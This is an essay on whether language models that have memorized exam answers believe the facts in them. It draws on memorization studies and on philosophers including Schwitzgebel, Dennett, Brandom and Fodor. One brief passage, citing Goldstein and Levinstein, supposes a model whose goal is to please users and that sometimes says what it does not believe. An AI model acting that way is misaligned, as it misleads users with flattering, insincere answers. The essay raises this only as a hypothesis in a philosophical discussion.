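The same study looked for stored passages by hiding one of the wrong options, telling the models which option was correct, and asking them to fill in the missing text from the rest of the item. Knowing that mercury is liquid at room temperature would not tell someone that tin was among the wrong options. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases on average, and Qwen3-235B did so in 21.4%. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series. The study assumed that guesses would almost never succeed and did not measure how often they did, so the true share of stored items is probably lower than these figures.

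### From one wording to many

A model can also store a statement word for word and be unable to use it to answer a question. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) found an early form of this problem in RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words. After being trained to complete statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", RoBERTa correctly completed versions with "is from" in only 20% of cases, and versions with "who is from" in 35%. The new phrasings do not mean quite the same as the old one, but the model had the relevant information and mostly failed to apply it.

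In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used biographies of 100,000 invented people to study the problem. Each biography gave six facts, including the person's birth date, university and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, so the models could not have memorized the answers to the test questions.

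When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned the text but answered the questions poorly, with accuracy as low as 0%. Neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. Accuracy rose considerably when the training data described the same people in several wordings or with the sentences in different orders.

Probes suggested that after varied training, the models had attached the facts to the person's name, so the name in a question was enough to retrieve them. Without variation, the information seemed to be spread over the other words of the biography, which a short question does not contain. In this report's terms, repeating one text tends to produce a stored passage, and variation turns its content into a fact that the model can retrieve from many wordings.

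A large model has therefore probably stored "mercury is liquid at room temperature" as a retrievable fact, because it appears in different wordings on so many pages. An obscure item that appears on the web only as a copied flashcard is more likely to be stored only as a passage of text. Even that is uncertain, since Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people helped the models answer questions about others whose biographies came in a single form.

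Whether a model retrieves a fact can also depend on the direction in which it is asked. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to produce the reverse, "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on a sentence saying that a composer wrote an opera might name the opera when asked what the composer wrote, but fail to name the composer when asked who wrote the opera.

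Later work has made this finding more precise. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inference, since "Mercury is a metal" does not imply "A metal is mercury". A fair test has to use the inverse relation, such as "was written by" for "wrote". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) adds that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible, so learning from ordinary language gives models little basis for treating them as reversible.

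*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to distinguish two possible causes of reversal failures. Models might fail because they have not grasped how a relation and its inverse are connected, or because they learn to predict text from left to right. The results favoured the second explanation. When the training data contained facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

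A model's failure to reverse a statement is therefore weak evidence that it has stored only a string. The model may have stored information that it can retrieve in one direction but not the other. It is better to ask which wordings and directions let the model retrieve a fact than to expect it to retrieve every stored fact from any prompt.

### Representation and table look-up

A stored letter resembles an entry in a look-up table, which lists inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Some critics of language models describe them as enormous tables of this kind, with outputs chosen partly by chance. The philosopher Cameron Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that look-up cannot fully explain the models' behaviour and that representations drive part of it.

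On Yetman's account, an internal state represents some feature of the world or of the input if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

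A map of Toronto meets these conditions when a driver uses it to navigate, but not when the driver uses it only to soak up spilled milk.

Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers removed about a quarter of the possible games from its training data, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on test games that included games from the removed quarter. A table of memorized sequences would have lacked entries for many of those positions. Other researchers found internal states that tracked which player held each square. When they changed a square's state from one player to the other, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

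In another experiment, a language model had to name colours from their numerical codes after seeing examples from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole scheme, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model is very unlikely to have memorized these new pairs, but the correct name was among its top three answers 36% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random.

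These cases refute the claim that models only ever look things up, which is all Yetman wants to establish. Yetman accepts that table look-up sometimes drives their behaviour, and gives no general account of when it does. So the cases do not show that any particular answer of "B" came from a representation of mercury.

Researchers can apply the four conditions to a single item, however. Suppose an internal state leads from the text of the question about metals to "B". Suppose also that when researchers disable this state, the model loses that one answer but still says that mercury flows at room temperature and explains how thermometers work. The state would then have no role in the model's other behaviour concerning mercury. It might represent which question the prompt contains, but there would be little reason to say that it represents mercury as liquid. This would not prove that the state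 doesn't represent mercury as liquid, because Yetman claims only that the conditions are sufficient for representation, not that they are necessary.

A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still be repeating a memorized answer. Some critics suggest that language models retrieve answers approximately, by matching a new input to similar stored ones. Yetman replies that such a system must still represent features of its inputs to compare them. This is convincing, but those may be features of the text alone. A model could recognize a paraphrase of the question about metals and output its stored "B" without using any information about mercury.

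Yetman also warns against reading too much into behaviour. In one example, Maha drives home from work by a memorized route. One day she has to collect her children from school on the way, which she has never done from that starting point. If she gets there, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a simple rule that happened to work. Similarly, a correct answer to a reworded question makes it more likely that a model has usable information, but does not show how the model found the answer.

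Researchers can look inside the model, but an output may have two sufficient causes. If the stored letter and the information about mercury would each lead to "B", disabling only one leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers would have to disable them separately and together to discover that both were there, and would still have to work out which one produced the answer when neither was disabled.

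## What counts as believing, and what each theory says about a memorized answer

Even if researchers knew exactly what a model had stored for the question about metals, they would still need an account of belief to decide whether the model believes that mercury is liquid at room temperature. Philosophers have three main accounts. On the dispositional account, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. On the representational account, it is to have an internal state that has the proposition as its content and functions as a belief. On interpretivism, a system believes a proposition if its behaviour makes most sense to an observer who credits it with that belief.

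To compare the theories, let p be the proposition that mercury is liquid at room temperature, and imagine three models that have each stored only one kind of answer. The letter model stores only the letter of the answer, tied to the text of the question. The page model stores a page of a revision guide, with the question, the options, the answer and the sentence "Mercury is liquid at room temperature." The fact model stores the fact itself and can retrieve it when prompted in many different wordings.

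### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional dispositional account identifies believing p with being disposed to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes p tends to agree when others state it, to look surprised if it turns out to be false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it when making plans.

This version has a problem because the same belief can lead to different behaviour. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think umbrellas help. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong might never have shown it. Many dispositionalists now hold a more liberal view. They let the description of one belief refer to other beliefs, and they also count private dispositions, such as a tendency to draw a conclusion silently.

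Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* defends the liberal view and compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts are people disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and the details of their brains matter only because they support that pattern. How the pattern arose matters just as little. A model that learned about mercury from a thousand copies of one flashcard could therefore believe p as well as one that learned about it from chemistry books, if it now behaves like a believer.

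The pattern also includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. Schwitzgebel therefore holds that a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best. Since people may disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel also defines a substitute, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model might have belief* in p if it meets these conditions:

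1. It consistently outputs p, or text with similar content, when someone asks directly about p.
2. It frequently outputs p when p is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies p, claims not to know whether p is true, or denies what plainly follows from p.
4. It commonly draws conclusions from p and its other beliefs* when they matter to its output.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

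The letter model outputs "B" after one particular text, which does not meet even the first condition. Nothing it has stored would stop it from denying p in the next conversation. The page model can produce the whole sentence about mercury, but only when the prompt resembles the page. The fact model meets the first condition, and whether it meets the others depends on what else it does with the information. If it answered every direct question about mercury correctly but never used the answer to explain how old thermometers work, it would have only part of the pattern.

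Schwitzgebel tried such a test in March 2025 by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that models of the time probably had no belief* about such matters but probably did have one about the capital of France. Those models are now out of date, but the example shows why a tester has to check each proposition separately.

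### Belief as a representation in use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the representational account as the view that someone believes p if and only if they have a representation of p that plays the right role in their thinking. The representation must be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to achieve goals.

The letter model has no state with the content p, so it has no state that could play the role of a belief that p. Its stored link resembles a much simpler mechanism that the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards deeper water, where there is less of the oxygen that harms them. The magnets arguably represent the direction of safe water, but Dretske denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because he thought belief requires many connected representations, acquired partly by learning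 and ready to guide behaviour. The stored letter, unlike the magnets, is a product of training, but it is just as isolated from other representations.

The page model is a harder case, since it has stored a sentence that encodes p. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory. It proposes that the best candidate for an agent's belief in a proposition is a sentence in that memory with the proposition as its content. Such a sentence can affect what the agent does over a whole day, such as when it organizes a Valentine's Day party. The page model produces its sentence when given the text that precedes it on the page, and the sentence affects nothing else the model does, so it is not a good candidate for a belief, even though the same words could be one in an agent's memory.

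On this account, the fact model believes p if a state with that content supplies its various answers and is available for inference. It does not need a separate state for everything it believes. People believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten and so on, but it is implausible that they store each of these beliefs. Many representationalists reply that people store the fact that there are eight and can quickly derive the rest. Similarly, a model could believe that mercury is liquid at 21°C without having stored that sentence.

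### Belief as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics, assume that the system's parts will work as designed, or attribute beliefs and desires to it and assume that it will act rationally. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this last method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

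In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) roughly define a system as having beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. A good explanation has to balance simplicity against accuracy, including accuracy about what the system would have done in other circumstances. A description of someone's cells could explain why they bought a cup of coffee, but it would be vastly more complicated than "they wanted coffee", and any gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the added complexity.

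By this standard, an interpretivist has no reason to attribute the belief to the letter model. Its answer to the original question fits both the hypothesis that it believes p and tries to answer correctly and the look-up hypothesis that it outputs "B" after a certain text. If a tester shuffles the options so that mercury is under A, the belief hypothesis predicts "A" and the look-up hypothesis predicts "B". The model outputs "B", so the look-up hypothesis is more accurate, and it is also simpler. The same goes for the page model, whose behaviour fits the rule "continue the page". For the fact model, a look-up hypothesis would have to list an output for every possible wording, while the belief hypothesis covers them all in a few words.

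Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together, so they can infer very little from a single answer. The answer "B" is as consistent with believing p and wanting to answer correctly as it is with believing that "B" is the accepted answer and wanting a high score. An observer needs to see more behaviour to choose between these interpretations.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

| | Dispositional account | Representational account | Interpretivism |
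|---|---|---|---|
| Letter model | No belief, since it has one output in one setting | No belief, since no state has the content p | No belief, since a rule about the text predicts more |
| Page model | No belief, or a very faint case of one | No belief, since the stored sentence does not play belief's role | No belief, for the same reason as the letter model |
| Fact model | Belief* if it also uses the fact and keeps to it | Belief if a state with the content p supplies its answers and inferences | Belief if the rest of its behaviour is coherent enough |

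On all three accounts, then, a bare letter does not amount to a belief about mercury. People do readily say that a chatbot "thinks the answer is B". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice provides a defeasible basis for attributing beliefs to language models, meaning one that further evidence can overturn. For the letter model, a single shuffled test may be enough.

The accounts disagree when a system's behaviour doesn't match its internal states. A model could answer hundreds of questions about mercury correctly, using a separate stored pair of text and answer for each. It could then behave like a believer even though none of its states has the content p. Conversely, a model might have a state with the content p that is ready for use in reasoning, while later training prevents it from discussing metals. A representationalist could say that this model still believes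 p. A dispositionalist could agree by treating the training as an obstacle, much as paralysis stops people from acting on their beliefs.

The theories also differ on whether a single stored item can be a belief. Representationalists allow this, while dispositionalists and interpretivists attribute the belief to the whole system and not to any item in it. A model that has stored both the letter and the general fact can therefore believe p on all three accounts, like the chemist who writes "B" purely from memory of the answer key.

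### Block's look-up machine

In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and outputs the next line. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, since its programmers did all the thinking, and so intelligence can't just be a capacity to respond sensibly. The case works equally well against purely behavioural accounts of belief, because the machine would answer every question about mercury correctly, and give all the right conclusions, just by looking up stored lines.

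Nobody could build the machine. If a person could make any of 100 sensible remarks at each of 40 turns, it would need 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, paths, about the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. But the objection does not depend on building it, because a definition of belief has to give the right result for imaginary cases too. Schwitzgebel accepts that behaviourists face cases of this sort. On their view, even a solid piece of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved exactly like a believer.

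A dispositionalist can reply that when people ask what others believe, they care about how those others will act and what conclusions they will draw, not about their internal architecture. Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions but very different internal architectures, so that Trina believes something and Jordan "schmelieves" it. People would want a word for what the two have in common, and it would be more useful than separate words for believing and schmelieving. Schwitzgebel suggests that "belief" meant, or should have meant, what they have in common all along.

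A liberal dispositionalist can also reply that the look-up machine is a borderline believer at best, because it behaves outwardly like a believer but there is little reason to think it has a believer's conscious experiences. This avoids the conclusion that the machine fully believes p. But it does not help distinguish look-up from other ways a language model might answer, because a model that lacks consciousness would be a borderline believer at best however it found its answers.

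Belief* is therefore open to Block's objection, at least as a definition, since a large enough table could meet all five conditions. The objection is much less damaging to belief* as a practical test. A real model has far too few weights to store a separate reply for every conversation, so if it keeps answering correctly in new wordings and new contexts, pure look-up is very unlikely. Block's machine also doesn't support counting a memorized "B" as a belief. The machine is a puzzle because it has a believer's whole pattern of behaviour, and the letter model has only one small piece of that pattern.

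### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the representational account testable. Researchers can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but this doesn't work with a language model, because it cannot spend its winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter all of a model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, which would mark sentences as true or false and help determine the output. They propose four criteria, each of which a candidate can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

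Accuracy requires that researchers' readings of the representation be mostly correct for claims on which the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that had classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the philosophers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently found some property that correlated with truth in the original statements.

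Coherence requires the marks to be logically consistent and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They should also extend to combinations of sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" also works for the two joined by "and". Coherence is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as consistent as a representation of truth.

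The third criterion, uniformity, requires the same representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Other researchers found weak evidence against uniformity, since positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different readings. Herrmann and Levinstein include the criterion partly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently from subject to subject, but researchers would then find it hard to read its beliefs on a subject they had not already studied.

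The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella on a rainy day, and researchers who shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice.

A bare stored letter does badly on these criteria:

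| Criterion | The letter model's stored "B" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It can score well, since a stored letter may match the answer key |
| Coherence | It fails, since the letter is lost under rewording and has no connection with "Mercury is not liquid at room temperature" |
| Uniformity | It fails, since "B" goes with mercury in this question and with unrelated content in others |
| Use | It fails, since altering the link changes one answer and nothing else |

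The model does use the stored letter, in the sense that the letter determines its output. But many internal states influence a model's output without being beliefs, including those that make it end a sentence with a full stop. The criterion requires the kind of use that a belief has, which is much wider, as the advice about umbrellas shows.

The criteria apply most naturally to a whole system for representing truth. They allow some of the system's beliefs to be false, so a wrong answer about mercury would not disqualify a model. Researchers would have to find such a system and then check whether an answer depended on it before they could apply the criteria to that answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a system.

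### Whether models have beliefs at all

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation and belief as separate questions. They argue that language models represent the world, because the models' internal states carry information about it, affect their outputs and meet several other conditions that philosophers have proposed. They are more cautious about beliefs, which also require stable dispositions to act, and consider the evidence inconclusive.

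Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the sceptical argument that models merely memorize answers and apply shallow rules of thumb to new questions. They reply that its strength depends on what representation requires. Memorized text can qualify if a state only has to carry information, but memorization may rule representation out if the state has to support reasoning about the world. The page model meets only the first requirement, since a reader could learn from its stored page that mercury is liquid, but the model cannot reason with that information.

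They also cite an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but most new ones wrong, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. With much more training, it learned a general method, became accurate on new sums, and then lost its memorized answers. If 9 + 5 was in the training data, the network could output "2" from memory early on and by calculation later.

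The experiment shows that memorizing an answer can be a stage on the way to something more general, but not that large models discard their memorized answers in the same way. The models that completed mathematics problems from the opening words had evidently retained a good deal of text, even though they could also solve problems.

Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable answers may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs. A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to say what the model believes. They suggest in reply that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe.

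Suppose each conversation involves a separate agent, and a tester checks for memorization by shuffling the options in a new conversation. If both conversations start from the same weights, the new answer is good evidence of what the original agent would have answered with the options in that order. On a dispositional theory, this is relevant to what the original agent believed, because dispositions concern what a system would do in other circumstances.

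In principle, one could defend any claim that a model believes something against contrary evidence by supposing that the model sometimes says things it does not believe. For the letter model, this would mean that it believes p but hides this whenever someone rewords the question. It is far simpler to suppose that the model has stored a letter.

### Partial belief

Many cases fall between the letter model and the fact model, with some of a believer's dispositions but not others. For example, a model that has stored the word "mercury" with the question can still answer correctly when the options are shuffled, but it can't answer a question about thermometers. Schwitzgebel suggests treating such mixed patterns as in-between cases, in which neither "it believes p" nor "it doesn't believe p" is quite right. Dennett likewise accepted that two incompatible interpretations of a system may be equally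 good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

People go through such stages too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker discusses a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what a doctor is, and who gradually comes to understand the fact as an adult does. At some point, Stalnaker says, the child "half" believes it. He explains this by which possibilities the child can rule out. The child may rule out that Daddy is a bus driver, for example, but not that he is a nurse. Similarly, a model might rule out zinc as the answer to one exam question without ruling out that mercury is solid in a warm laboratory. The child's case also raises the question of how much understanding a belief requires.

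This kind of degree is different from confidence, though the two are easily confused. Philosophers often represent confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and a language model also gives each possible output a probability. But the letter model could give "B" a probability of 0.99 without having any of a believer's other dispositions, so that probability need not reflect near-certainty about mercury. A person can also have the whole pattern of a belief and only moderate confidence, as when a parent believes that a child is at school while knowing that this could be wrong. Even very high confidence may not amount to belief, since someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery may be 99.99% sure of losing and still regard the result as open.

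Some representationalists have more trouble explaining partial belief, because if a belief is a stored symbol, like a sentence on a blackboard, the symbol seems to be either there or not. But a stored symbol can still play only part of a belief's role. For example, a state with the content p might be available when a model answers questions but not when it makes plans.

Even if belief comes in degrees, not every memorized letter is a small belief. If one matching output were enough for partial belief, a photocopier that reproduced the answer key would partly believe p too. For cases nearer the middle, Schwitzgebel advises asking whether attributing the belief is good enough for the purpose at hand. A tester who only wants to predict a model's next quiz answer can accept a fairly incomplete pattern, but accusing the model of lying requires a much fuller one.

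### Chalmers's quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to discuss belief in models without first deciding whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. He thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though not in areas where their answers conflict.

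The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. An interpretivist will say it is. A representationalist will ask which internal states produce the behaviour, and someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will ask whether the model is conscious. All of them can agree that a model quasi-believes p while disagreeing about whether it believes p.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn users' remarks into questions, and one could say it quasi-desired to know more about the users. Congdon suspects that modern language models differ from ELIZA in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which systems have real beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, similarly argues that interpretivism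 attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

How serious this is depends on which schemes of interpretation are appropriate. A permissive scheme would accept any reading that fits a system's outputs so far. The letter model would then quasi-believe that mercury is liquid at room temperature as soon as it output "B". Once shuffling put nickel under B, the same stored letter would give it a quasi-belief that nickel is liquid at room temperature. A stricter scheme, closer to Dennett's, would accept a reading only if it predicted behaviour better than a simple description of the mechanism. A short list of rules can predict ELIZA, and a single rule can predict the letter model, so the stricter scheme gives neither any quasi-beliefs. The stricter scheme is also more useful for testers, because it would require them to try other wordings and option orders before attributing even a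 quasi-belief about mercury.

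## How well a believer must understand what it believes

Stalnaker's child, who says "Daddy is a doctor" before understanding what a doctor is, resembles one that the theologian John Henry Newman discussed in *Assent considered as Apprehensive*, a chapter of *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). Newman's child asks what lucern (alfalfa, a fodder plant) is. An adult replies, "Lucern is medicago sativa, of the class Diadelphia and order Decandria", and the child obediently repeats this from then on. According to Newman, the child "speaks like a parrot". But if the adult says that lucern is food for cattle and points to cows grazing in a meadow, the child can genuinely accept the statement without ever having seen lucern.

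Newman calls the unconditional acceptance of a proposition assent. Being unconditional makes assent stronger than some beliefs, but it raises the same question of how much the thinker must understand. To assent to a sentence rather than merely say it, the thinker must apprehend it to some degree, which means interpreting its terms. Newman's rule is that the thinker must apprehend the predicate but need not apprehend the subject, because the predicate gives information about the subject. For example, "Trade is the interchange of goods" can inform someone who has no idea what trade is, provided they understand "the interchange of goods".

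This rule requires a model that accepts "Mercury is liquid at room temperature" to understand "liquid at room temperature" but not "mercury", which seems too weak a requirement. Suppose the child also hears that sainfoin, another fodder plant, is food for cattle. The child can now assent to both statements, but knows nothing about either plant except that cattle eat it. The two propositions are different, since one could be true and the other false, but the child understands nothing that would account for the difference. It comes only from the words, perhaps because of how other people use them.

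Newman's rule can also be too strong. Someone who has never heard of mercury might read "The metal that is liquid at room temperature is mercury." By the rule, this person cannot assent, because the unfamiliar word is in the predicate. They could assent to "Mercury is the metal that is liquid at room temperature," yet they would learn the same thing from both sentences. A better rule would require the thinker to understand enough of the sentence, in whatever position, to get some information from it. The child who repeats the botanical names does not meet this requirement, because the child gets no information from them.

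Newman also says that once the child learns that lucern is food for cattle, the child can take in new sentences, such as "That field is sown with lucern" and "Clover is not lucern." Later philosophers made this kind of reuse a requirement.

### Using a concept in more than one thought

Many philosophers hold that thoughts are made up of concepts, much as sentences are made up of words. In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, a condition on such thoughts. *The Generality of Particular Thought* discusses a version on which anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think of a as having other properties, and of other things as being F, for some reasonable range of cases. For example, someone who can think that mercury is liquid must also be able to think that mercury is heavy and that tin is liquid.

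The constraint concerns what someone can think, whether or not they believe it. A chemist can consider the thought that tin is liquid at room temperature and reject it. The constraint also does not require anyone to have particular concepts, so a person with no concept of bromine need not be able to think that bromine is liquid.

A thinker who can reuse concepts can form 50 × 40 = 2,000 simple thoughts from 90 concepts, 50 of substances and 40 of properties. A system that stored only whole sentences would need a separate entry for each of the 2,000, and could not use one entry to produce another. A stored "Mercury is liquid at room temperature" that a model can only output whole is such an entry, and a bare "B" does not even have parts to recombine.

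*Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes considerable debate about exactly what the Generality Constraint should say. On a very strong version, anyone who can think that mercury is liquid and that Tuesday is a holiday must also be able to think that Tuesday is liquid, but it is doubtful that such a thought exists. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues against a strong version and defends a weaker one. A sentence that a system can use in only one fixed form does not satisfy either version.

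Passing the test is weaker evidence that someone has a concept than failing it is evidence that they lack it, at least if testers look only at sentences. A simple program with a list of nouns and a list of adjectives could print all 2,000 combinations without having any thoughts about metals, so having a concept must take more than the ability to recombine words.

### Knowing what follows

Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which holds that the content of a concept consists in its role in reasoning, explains what the program lacks. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) imagines a wand that lights up when pointed at anything "grivey". Cats and doorknobs turn out to be grivey, while dogs and window shades do not. The user can apply the word correctly every time and still have no idea what they have found out, because nothing follows from a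 thing's being grivey.

Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are uninformative until the owner explains that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "sort later". Each sticker then has consequences for what to do with the box, and Brandom would say that it describes the box rather than merely labelling it.

Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. Unlike Newman's child, it responds to the right things. But it does not know that red things are coloured, or that something red cannot be green all over, so on Brandom's view it does not have the concept of red. Brandom adds that it doesn't matter whether such a response is innate or learned. By this standard, a stored "B" is only a label, however much training went into it.

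A label can still be useful to other people. A listener can conclude from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell. A tester could likewise treat a stored "B" as evidence of what the answer key contains. Brandom points out that when a person reports that a traffic light is red, listeners can also draw conclusions from the claim itself, such as that traffic should stop.

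Brandom also describes a more advanced ability to use a thought without asserting it. Someone who says "If mercury is liquid at room temperature, it will flow out of a broken thermometer" uses the thought that mercury is liquid as part of a larger thought, without stating that it is liquid. A model that can only output its sentence about mercury as the answer to one question cannot do this. Asking a model to reason from the supposition that mercury is solid would therefore be a good test of whether it can use the thought as well as repeat the sentence.

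It is harder to say which inferences a thinker must be able to make. A chemist can infer from "This is mercury" that each atom has 80 protons, and a child cannot. If every inference counted, the two would have different concepts of mercury, and hardly any two people would share a concept. If only some inferences count, inferentialists have to say which. Brandom thinks there is probably no point in arguing over the minimum standard for calling something a concept. People may set a standard low enough for the parrot to meet, as long as they do not then credit it with abilities that only a higher standard would guarantee.

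The philosopher James Higginbotham distinguished having a concept of something from having an adequate conception of it. *Philosophical Mastery and Conceptual Competence* (Blog of the APA, 2024) draws on Higginbotham and Jeffrey King to distinguish three grades of conceptual competence, which it calls, from lowest to highest, ordinary, analytic and evaluative. Most people could not say what separates a liquid from a very soft solid, but they still have many beliefs about liquids. If belief required more than an ordinary grasp, there would be very few believers, so it would be unfair to demand more of a language model.

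### Whether any single inference is necessary

On Jerry Fodor's theory, a thinker can have a concept without making any particular inferences. Horsey (2006) explains in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* that the theory makes a concept's content depend entirely on lawful relations between mind and world. A thinker has the concept of mercury if some state of theirs has the right lawful connection with mercury, even if they don't infer that mercury is a metal.

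A theory like this has to explain mistakes. A drop of molten solder might also make someone think "mercury", so why doesn't the thought mean "mercury or solder"? Fodor answered that solder causes the thought only because mercury does, and mercury would still cause it even if solder did not.

This theory does not support attributing the belief to the letter model, which has stored only "B" with the text of the question. The state that produces its answer is regularly connected with certain wording, and it would produce "B" just as readily if the answer key had been wrong about mercury. Fodor also held that thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thing can generally think others built from the same parts. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* notes that systematicity and the Generality Constraint are equivalent, at least in some forms. Fodor denied that having a concept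 requires any particular inference, but he did not expect thinkers to have concepts they can use in only one thought.

Timothy Williamson reached a similar conclusion about inference by considering odd but competent speakers. He attacks the view that, necessarily, whoever understands "Every vixen is a female fox" assents to it. Wikforss discusses his examples in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes, from reading on the internet, that there are no vixens. So he doubts even that every vixen is a vixen. Stephen rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" because he considers "vixen" a vague word and believes that sentences with vague words can be neither true nor false.

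Williamson regards both as fully competent speakers because they use their words normally elsewhere, and in his view "unorthodoxy at one point can be compensated for by orthodoxy on many others". Someone fails to understand a word when they have no contact with the social practice of using it, or too little contact to take part fluently.

Paul Boghossian replies in Boghossian and Williamson (2020), *Debating the A Priori*, that understanding consists in the dispositions to assent that a thinker has when considering a sentence by itself. Peter might find "All vixens are vixens" compelling when he considers it by itself, and reject it only because of his theories. Wikforss is sceptical of replies of this kind, because positing a hidden disposition to agree seems ad hoc when there is no evidence that the speaker has one.

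Wikforss accepts that no single sentence can serve as a test of understanding, but thinks Williamson goes too far in denying any connection between understanding and belief. Williamson gives each of his speakers a story that explains their odd opinion. If someone doubted for no reason that vixens are female foxes, it would be hard to maintain that they understood the word "vixen". Tyler Burge gives a similar example of a speaker who claims to drink orangutans for breakfast. A strange habit or a fraudulent miracle cure could explain the remark, but without some such explanation, the speaker probably means orange juice.

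Wikforss's version seems more plausible, because without some such limit two speakers could use "vixen" in completely different ways and both count as understanding it. But the two philosophers' standards lead to the same result for memorized strings. A system that produced "Every vixen is a female fox" on cue, and nothing else about vixens, would pass the test that both philosophers reject but wouldn't show the wider pattern of use that both rely on.

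### From concepts to memorized strings

These views make it possible to state an argument about memorized answers, where p is again the proposition that mercury is liquid at room temperature:

1. Believing p requires having the concepts in p.
2. Having a concept requires being able to use it beyond one fixed sentence.
3. Repeating a bare memorized string shows no such ability.
4. So repeating the string is not evidence of believing p.

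Someone could reject premise 1 by treating propositions as sets of possible situations. A set of situations has no concepts as parts, so perhaps a thinker can believe p without having any particular concepts. But the believer would still have to distinguish situations in which mercury is liquid from those in which it is not, and producing one string in response to one text does not require that either.

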